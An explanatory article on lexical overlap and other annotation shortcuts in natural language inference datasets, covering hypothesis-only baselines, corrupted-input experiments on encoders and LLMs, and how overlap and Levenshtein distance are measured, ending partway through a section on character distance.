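# Lexical overlap as a shortcut in natural language inference, and whether edit distance explains drops in accuracy

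## What is natural language inference, and what is a shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, which it judges against the premise. It labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise leaves the hypothesis open. Many papers use an older name, recognising textual entailment (RTE), for the same task. Researchers use NLI mainly to test language understanding, but a model can get many labels right from surface clues, such as how many words the two sentences share. When accuracy then falls on new data, a change in the number of shared words is one possible explanation.

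*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from this premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. Some datasets merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment.

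Logicians and linguists use "entailment" more strictly, to mean that the second sentence is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. In NLI, the standard is what a reader would ordinarily infer. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, reproduces the guidelines of the early RTE challenges, a series of public competitions. Under the second set, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, and they accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one item, a man named Shapiro had an office in Century City, and the inference was that he worked there. He could in principle work somewhere else and never go to his office, but the organisers thought this so unlikely that they still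 counted the item as entailment.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal from semantic entailment, which the strict sense of entailment can conflate. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight", given the usual meanings of "thin" and "overweight". It does not formally entail it, because formal entailment must hold however those two words are reinterpreted. The paper calls the use of human judgements to decide what entails what "entailment by democracy", and considers it reasonable for studying everyday language.

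Datasets differ in how probable a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) required annotators to mark plausible but unstated details as neutral, under the rule that "sounds likely" is not entailment. Those annotators might well label the example about Shapiro's office differently. A model can therefore lose accuracy between two datasets simply because their annotators used different thresholds.

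### How researchers built SNLI, MNLI and XNLI

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. They showed the captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus has 550,152 training pairs, plus 10,000 each for development and testing.

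The captions also made contradiction easier to define. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. But if we assume that two sentences always describe the same event, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as a report of a Supreme Court appointment and a remark about a lunchtime sandwich. Because both sentences were tied to a single photo, workers could usually assume that they described the same scene.

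Captions describe little besides concrete visual scenes, so in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) applied nearly the same procedure to ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs from only five of the genres, while the development and test sets cover all ten. Researchers therefore report accuracy on "matched" items, from the five training genres, and on "mismatched" items, from the other five.

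In both corpora, four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label among the five became the official one. All five labels matched for 58% of the pairs, and about 2% had no majority.

The order of work matters most for shortcuts, because the label came first and the worker then wrote a sentence to fit it. Any habit for producing false sentences, such as adding "not" to the premise, therefore became a pattern tied to the label "contradiction". Workers did more than make small edits to the premise, however. Williams and colleagues found that only 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses differ from their premises by deletion alone.

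XNLI extends MNLI's evaluation data to 15 languages, including English. Because the MNLI test labels were private, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, first collected 7,500 new English pairs in the same way, with 250 premises from each of the ten genres and three hypotheses for each premise. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately, so that the premise would not influence the translation of the hypothesis. The researchers copied the labels from English, although translation can change the correct label. In one case, "upright", which followed from "standing", became "sitting upright" in Chinese, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Such cases seem to be rare, as two bilingual annotators recovered the English label for 85% of a sample of English items and 83% of a sample of French ones. Separate translation can also reduce the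 number of words a premise and hypothesis share, because a translator may render the same English word differently in each, as Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) point out in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*.

### Encoders, prompted models and chance

Researchers commonly use one of two methods to get a label from a language model. In the older method, they add a layer that outputs a score for each label to an encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune the network, which means adjusting its weights on labelled pairs, usually MNLI's, until the correct label tends to score highest. For a language such as Basque, they can fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English pairs and apply it directly to Basque, machine-translate the training pairs into Basque, or machine-translate the Basque test items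 into English.

The newer way is to prompt a large language model (LLM) with the two sentences and an instruction to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The prompt may include a few solved examples or ask the model to reason before answering. Researchers take the answer from the generated text or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the three answer words.

Fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs now reach similar accuracy on MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, an LLM not fine-tuned on the task. However, a prompted LLM may favour one answer word whatever the input, and the paper attributes the low score of another model, Muse Glimmer 30B (67.2%), to such a bias. A fine-tuned encoder could learn shortcuts from its hundreds of thousands of labelled training pairs,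 which were produced by the same procedure as the test items. Researchers can search those pairs for patterns, but an LLM's training data are usually closed to inspection.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing among k equally likely labels scores 1/k, which is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. Always giving the most common label can score higher. On SNLI it scores 34.3% with three labels, but 66% when neutral and contradiction are merged, because about two thirds of the pairs are then non-entailments. Bowman and colleagues report 71.9% on this two-label version for a system that relied on edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one sentence into the other. That is about 22 points above random guessing, but only about 6 points above always answering non-entailment.

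The baseline also affects how bad a fall in accuracy is. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis express a fall as the share of above-chance performance that remains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the original items, s_pert is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is chance. A model that drops from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its above-chance accuracy if there are three labels, but only 25% if there are two.

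### Shortcuts, artefacts and distribution shift

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term for the rule a model builds on such a feature, which works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this, because location and shape give the same answers on those pictures.

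The change of layout is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Shift is common in NLI. A model trained on MNLI's original English and tested on XNLI's translations, for example, has to process a different kind of text, even if the translations are excellent. Shift does not always lower accuracy. Williams and colleagues trained a neural network, ESIM, that scored 72.3% on genres from its training data and 72.1% on genres it had never seen. Shift lowers accuracy when it disturbs something the model depends on, and knowing that a shift occurred is not enough to identify what that is.

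An annotation artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from its writers' habits, such as using negation words in contradictions. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, formally define dataset artefacts in general. Let f(x) be 1 if an item x has some feature and 0 if it does not. The feature is an artefact if f(x) correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in an ideal distribution that represents the real task. Artefacts offer shortcuts, but not every shortcut comes from an annotator's habits. For example, cows really do stand on grass, but a classifier that uses grass to identify cows can still make mistakes.

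Lexical overlap, the degree to which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, is an awkward case because it is clearly not a valid rule for inferring entailment, yet it is relevant to meaning. In the example of the dogs, the entailed hypothesis shares just one word with the caption ("are"), while the neutral one shares three. But changing the overlap can change the meaning, whereas a star's position has no bearing on its shape. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and also removes the entailment.

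Joshi and colleagues describe this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item without it would produce the label. Overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment but a low probability of sufficiency, so it is a mistake to treat overlap as enough for entailment. If this is right, overlap would probably correlate somewhat with entailment even in a flawless dataset, and the formal definition of an artefact fits it poorly.

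### Three claims about overlap

People who say that overlap is a problem in NLI may mean that overlap predicts the label in a dataset, that a model uses overlap to choose its answers, or that a change in overlap caused a particular drop in accuracy. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) includes the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the correct label is non-entailment. If most training pairs with this much overlap are entailments, overlap predicts the label in the training data. A model that works out who paid whom does not use that correlation, so it will still label this pair correctly.

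Now suppose that another model gives some weight to overlap and some to the grammar of "was paid by", and that the grammar just wins. Somebody replaces "paid" in both sentences with a regional verb that was missing from the training data. The grammatical evidence weakens, and the model switches to "entailment". This model does use overlap, and overlap helped to tip it into the error. But the two sentences share exactly as many words as before, so no change in overlap can have caused the fall. (A model that used overlap and nothing else would not have changed its answer at all.)

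McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs with full overlap that are labelled entailment and 261 that are not. These counts are good evidence about the dataset, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that a given model may or may not exploit an artefact, and that statistics on the data alone cannot show whether it does. *Competency Problems* (2021) therefore tests first for biased features in the data and then for their effect on models. Even for a single model, reliance on overlap can depend on the test items. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) found less of it in natural examples than in HANS, the artificial test set that McCoy and colleagues built from pairs like the one above.

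Showing that a shortcut caused a drop in accuracy is even harder than showing that a model uses it. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on two sets of high-overlap non-entailments. It got 93.6% right on those from MNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS. Since overlap is high in both sets, it cannot explain the gap by itself, and Joshi and colleagues point to constructions in HANS, such as the passive, that are rare in MNLI. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025) make a causal claim in *Lost in Variation?* when they conclude that overlap did not cause their models' drop in accuracy on Basque and Spanish dialects.

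## How much can a model predict from the hypothesis alone?

Some NLI shortcuts don't involve overlap, because they lie entirely in the hypothesis. To find them, researchers delete the premise from every training and test pair, train a new classifier on the hypotheses alone, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. Nobody can tell whether "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from a premise they haven't seen, so if the classifier beats this baseline by a wide margin, the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels.

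### The experiments of 2018

Three groups ran this test on SNLI in 2018, and each got roughly double the baseline. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier whose only inputs were single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on matched items and 52.3% on mismatched ones, against about 35%. Some of those correct answers are luck. If the classifier could predict some labels from the hypothesis and picked the rest at random, it could predict about half of the labels on SNLI and three in ten on MNLI.

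To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would if words and labels were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Entailed hypotheses tend to be vague. They contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the premise probably had "dog", "guitar" or "beach", and they replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise leaves open, through modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") and reasons ("because"). Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also often mention sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo, and cats, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from SNLI's instructions, where the hypotheses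 for the example of the two dogs in a field include "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

No single word predicts the label for much of the dataset. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, none occurs in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. The classifier succeeds by combining many cues that each apply to few examples.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Deleting words would produce both short hypotheses and high overlap, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect the overlap.

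Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural classifier on ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the largest gain on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%), and on the other four it gave the most common label every time. On one dataset, FN+, the classifier seems to have used grammar as a guide to the label. A program had created the dataset by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. Another dataset, SPR, asks about properties such as whether someone in an event was sentient. Even without a premise, "Experts were sentient"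 is a safer guess than "The campaign was sentient". The classifier scored 86.6% on SPR, above the best published result for systems that could read the premise (80.6%). This looks more like general knowledge than an annotation artefact, although it still avoids the task of judging one sentence against another.

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) compared SNLI with SICK, a smaller dataset that also describes everyday scenes in similar vocabulary. A classifier based on word counts scored 63.3% on SNLI's hypotheses, but on SICK it only matched the baseline of 56.7%. People wrote SNLI's hypotheses to fit a label, while SICK's creators derived its sentences with hand-made rules. This suggests that the clues to the label in SNLI came from how people wrote the hypotheses rather than from the subject matter. However, SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, so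 the classifier also had far less to learn from.

### Do models use these clues when they can see the premise?

A model that can read both sentences doesn't have to use these clues, but Gururangan and colleagues argued that models did. They divided the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, then one of the strongest NLI models, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. But some easy items may also be easier inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", where the word "animal" is itself a clue to entailment.

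Tsuchiya tested this more directly by training two neural models on complete SNLI pairs, then replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". One of them still scored 66.0% on the easy items, but only 33.7% on the hard ones. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa uninformative premises and found a gap of 23.3 points between easy and hard items. These models had clearly learned the clues, but a model that relies on clues when the premise is useless might still use the premise when it is informative.

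Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models rely on the hypothesis alone. They took SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, probably with the help of clues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking the ox in a lush green field, and in the new one, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer, which was now wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new correct label for 76% to 90% of the items in five of the six possible label changes, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

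So RoBERTa had learned the clues but did not depend on them entirely. Srikanth and Rudinger call a high hypothesis-only score a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the premise. That seems right, but how much a model ignores the premise has to be measured case by case. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended their approach to more tasks, datasets and models, including prompted ones, and found that reliance on one part of the input varies with the task and the data.

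A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did alone. A model could score 100% without understanding anything, and a hypothesis-only test would miss the pattern. They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only BERT raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun would rarely help a person. Overlap likewise exists only between two sentences, so a model can score well by counting shared words even on a dataset that passes the hypothesis-only test.

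### Writing hypotheses to fool a model

If writers' habits cause the problem, one remedy is to reward writers for avoiding them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea in a dataset called ANLI. Each writer received a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would label incorrectly. If the model labeled it correctly, the writer tried again. The development and test sets contain only hypotheses that the model mislabeled and whose target labels other people confirmed. The researchers collected the data in three rounds, using BERT in the first and RoBERTa models, retrained on data from the earlier rounds, in the next two.

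The clues that a model learns from SNLI and MNLI hypotheses did not help it on ANLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on hypotheses from those two datasets scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI, but between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, which is no better than chance. But ANLI has some clues of its own. When Nie and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only model on ANLI instead, it scored 51.0% on the first round and about 42% on the other two.

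Models can predict labels from the hypothesis alone even more accurately when LLMs, rather than people, write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three LLMs the instructions that SNLI's workers had followed. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The LLMs were very repetitive, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set that GPT-4 wrote.

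A weak test can also make a new dataset appear cleaner than it is. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, and treats this as evidence against simple artefacts. But the scores come from LLMs prompted with the hypotheses, not from a classifier trained on them. An LLM that has never seen the dataset's labels cannot have learned the clues specific to that dataset, so its low score is weaker evidence than a low score from a trained classifier would be.

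### Removing nouns and shuffling words

Another way to look for clues is to corrupt both sentences until a person could no longer judge them, then measure the model's accuracy. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed every noun from MNLI's test pairs. One premise became "The intends that with appropriate in developing this", and its hypothesis became "The discourages to consult with any". BERT correctly labelled this pair a contradiction, and its overall accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. The researchers also removed other classes of words and found no clear correlation between accuracy and how many words the two sentences still shared.

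That left open whether LLMs behave the same way, and if so, why. An LLM might label a damaged item correctly because it saw the original during training. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment with four fine-tuned encoders and eight LLMs, using up to 19 kinds of damage. They compared systems by R, the share of above-chance performance that remains after the damage. For example, removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 87.8% to 72.8%, an R of 72%.

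Damaged input also pushed some LLMs towards a single answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items and, measured by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. The researchers corrected for this where they could by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring one. This raised DeepSeek's figure to 49%, so much of its apparent loss was a shift in its default answer.

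The table gives Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's corrected results for six LLMs. Each cell shows the percentage of above-chance performance kept on MNLI, followed by the average across ANLI's three rounds.

| Model | Nouns removed | Words shuffled | Premise hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 46 / 15 | 27 / 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 52 / 2 | 39 / 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 52 / 2 | 32 / 24 |
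| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 32 / 18 | 17 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 46 / 26 | 26 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 42 / 21 | 29 / 33 |

With nouns removed, the systems that answered directly, including RoBERTa and Mistral Large 3, all kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its accuracy on undamaged items was also higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI (71.8%). These results come from one model on 400 items per dataset and are not corrected for default answers, so it is too early to say that reasoning removes the gap.

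Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to clues in MNLI that survive the damage. But with the premise hidden, three of the six models kept more on ANLI than on MNLI (last column of the table), so clues in the hypothesis cannot fully explain the gap. Some of it may come from clues that need both sentences, such as overlap among the remaining words. ANLI's passages are also full of names, dates and quantities, so removing words may destroy more of the information a reader needs. The results of removing only numerals support this. The four models tested this way, which exclude GPT-4o and DeepSeek, kept 96% to 98% on MNLI and 65% to 71% on ANLI.

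The hidden-premise results matter most for the question of overlap. A hypothesis with no premise has nothing to overlap with, so whatever accuracy remains cannot come from overlap. For these LLMs it is 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. A model trained on hypotheses can do better: the hypothesis-only RoBERTa of Nie and colleagues reached about half of the above-chance accuracy of the same model trained on both sentences. No measure of overlap, edit distance included, can account for this part of a score. If a translation or a change of dialect disguises a clue such as "never", accuracy could fall even though the two sentences share as many words as before. (With both sentences available, a model might still reach some of the same answers by another route, so these figures show how much accuracy is possible without overlap, and not how a model normally gets it.)

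### Memorisation or shortcuts?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between a model's exposure to the test material and how well it withstands damage. OLMo's training data are public, so they could search an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, but only 21% of MNLI's. If exposure helped, robustness should have been greater on ANLI. They also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not, for four models under several kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrased copies, and the other models' training data are closed, so memorisation remains possible for them.

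The evidence for shortcuts is better, though it varies across models. The researchers trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier and again divided MNLI into easy and hard items. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on easy items. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo showed the same pattern, but the models available only through a provider mostly did not. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones.

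To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them. They wrote 168 to MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples, and 148 "cue-free" ones to instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items paired earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences. LLMs' hypotheses can be full of clues, but the cue-free instructions worked fairly well. The MNLI hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, which is much closer to chance but suggests that a few clues remained.

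When nouns were removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). Memorisation cannot explain this reversal, because none of the models could have seen the items. The reversal fits the idea that small words such as "not" and "some" carry many of the clues. The test is imperfect, though, because keeping only nouns and verbs also removes adjectives and adverbs, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

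A model can keep its accuracy on damaged inputs without relying on clues in the wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested six LLMs on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. Without the evidence, the five models also tested on MNLI kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions, by a measure that ignores default answers. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models had probably learned much of the biology during training.

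Every LLM scored between 93% and 98% on the undamaged cue-free items. A model that can solve a benchmark using cues may therefore still be able to draw the inference, but its score on that benchmark doesn't show whether it can. Srikanth and Rudinger's results with edited premises suggest the same for an encoder.

The 93% to 98% range is probably too high, however. Fourteen volunteers, none a native English speaker, checked the items, and most items received a label from only one person. The researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem, which would tend to remove difficult cases. They also used a single prompt template for each task, so different wording might change the absolute scores. The instructions for cue-free items targeted clues in the hypothesis, so the models could still have benefited from words that the two sentences shared.

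## How is the overlap between two sentences measured?

To study the effect of shared words, researchers need to measure how much two sentences overlap, but different measures can give different results, as two examples from McCoy and colleagues show. In pair A, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", which does not follow from the premise. In pair B, the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", which does follow.

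### Comparing sets of words

The simplest measure is containment, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as:

containment = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h stands for the words of the hypothesis and p for those of the premise. Containment is 0 for the premise "A couple sits in the grass" and the hypothesis "People are outside", although the premise entails the hypothesis. It is 1 for both pair A and pair B, because every word in each hypothesis also appears in its premise.

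Containment ignores the order of the words and what they refer to. In an example from Rajaee and colleagues, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Containment is again 1, because "man" occurs elsewhere in the premise, but a different person is giving the hug in the hypothesis.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that the sentences share by the number of different words in the two sentences together:

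Jaccard = |h ∩ p| / |h ∪ p|

In pairs A and B, the premise has six different words ("the" occurs twice) and the hypothesis has four of them, so both pairs score 4/6, or 0.67. Unlike containment, Jaccard stays the same if the premise and hypothesis are swapped. It also falls when the premise has many words that are not in the hypothesis. Every word in "A little kid in blue sledding" is also in "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill", so containment is 1, but Jaccard is only 0.6.

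Entailment runs in one direction, which is a reason to prefer an overlap measure that treats the premise and hypothesis differently. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) divides the overlap by the length of the hypothesis for this reason. It contrasts this with MNLI's "word overlap" tag, which marks pairs whose sentences share more than 70% of their tokens.

Small decisions about what counts as the same word can change all these scores. If a program splits sentences at spaces and leaves the full stops attached, "actor." and "actor" become different words, and containment for pair B drops from 1 to 3/5. Pair A still scores 1, because both of its sentences end in "actor." The figures below are calculated from lower-case text without punctuation.

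Some researchers give rare words more weight, so that a shared "judge" counts for more than a shared "the". *XNLIeu* (2024), which extended XNLI to Basque, represents each sentence as a TF-IDF vector, a list of numbers with one entry per word. An entry is high if the word is frequent in the sentence but rare in the collection. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 0 if the sentences share no words and 1 if they give the same relative weight to the same words. The score for a pair therefore also depends on the other sentences in the collection.

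### Checking the order

McCoy and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the hypothesis must appear in the premise as an unbroken run of words. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced". Of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with full containment, 1,346 pass this test. Pairs A and B both fail it.

McCoy and colleagues call such a run a subsequence, but computer scientists usually allow a subsequence to have gaps, as long as the order stays the same. Under this looser definition, the hypothesis in pair A does not follow from its premise but is still a subsequence of it, because deleting "was" and "by" from the premise leaves the hypothesis. The hypothesis in pair B does follow, but it is not a subsequence, because the premise mentions the judge before the actor and the hypothesis reverses them.

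### Levenshtein distance

A subsequence test gives only a yes-or-no result. Levenshtein distance measures how far apart two strings are by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. The units are usually characters, but they can also be words.

Trying every possible series of edits would take too long, so the standard algorithm solves small versions of the problem first. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i units of the premise and the first j units of the hypothesis. Turning i units into nothing takes i deletions, and building j units from nothing takes j insertions:

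D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Every other value is the smallest of three options:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

The first option deletes unit i of the premise, and the second inserts unit j of the hypothesis. The third pairs the two units, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one replaces the other.

The table below applies this to the words of pair B, with the premise down the side and the hypothesis along the top.

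| | (start) | the | actor | paid | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| was | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| paid | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| by | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| actor | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The cell in row "judge" and column "actor" holds the distance from "the judge" to "the actor". Deleting "judge" would give 1 + 1 = 2, and so would inserting "actor". Replacing "judge" with "actor" gives 0 + 1 = 1, the smallest of the three, so the cell holds 1. In row "paid" and column "paid", the words match, so the value is the same as in the cell diagonally above it to the left, which is 2. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the whole sentences, which is 4. One way to get from the first sentence to the second in four edits is to replace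 "judge" with "actor", delete "was" and "by", and replace the final "actor" with "judge".

Some versions of edit distance give substitutions more weight. Lecture slides from Stanford University give an example in which two strings are 5 apart if every edit counts as 1, but 8 apart if a substitution counts as 2. With the second weighting, the word distance for pair B rises from 4 to 6, while pair A stays at 2 because it needs only deletions.

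### The two pairs compared

| Measure | Pair A (not entailed) | Pair B (entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unbroken run of words | no | no |
| Subsequence with gaps | yes | no |
| Word distance | 2 | 4 |
| Word distance ÷ longer length | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Character distance | 7 | 17 |
| Character distance ÷ longer length | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Each set measure gives the two pairs the same score. Both distance measures give pair B, the entailed pair, a larger distance than pair A. A model that answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise would get pair B right and pair A wrong. A model that answered "entailment" only when the edit distance was small could get both wrong.

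The passive causes this because it puts the person who was paid at the start of the sentence, so a true restatement in the active voice has to swap the two nouns. Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *MorphNLI* with a system that turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits and judges each step. A language model chooses the edits, which apply to words and phrases. When the premise was passive and the hypothesis active, the system produced sentences such as "Someone are being put into a pot by a man", so the researchers first converted both sentences to the active voice. Doing the same to pairs A and B reverses their ranking. The premise of pair B becomes identical to its hypothesis, with a distance of 0, while pair A becomes "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor", with a word distance of 2.

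### What character distance mixes together

Studies of NLI often report the character distance between premise and hypothesis, the premise-hypothesis distance, as an inverse measure of overlap. But several things besides shared words affect it, and the most important is length. If |p| and |h| are now the lengths of the two sentences in characters, the distance D always lies between two limits:

| |p| − |h| | ≤ D ≤ max(|p|, |h|)

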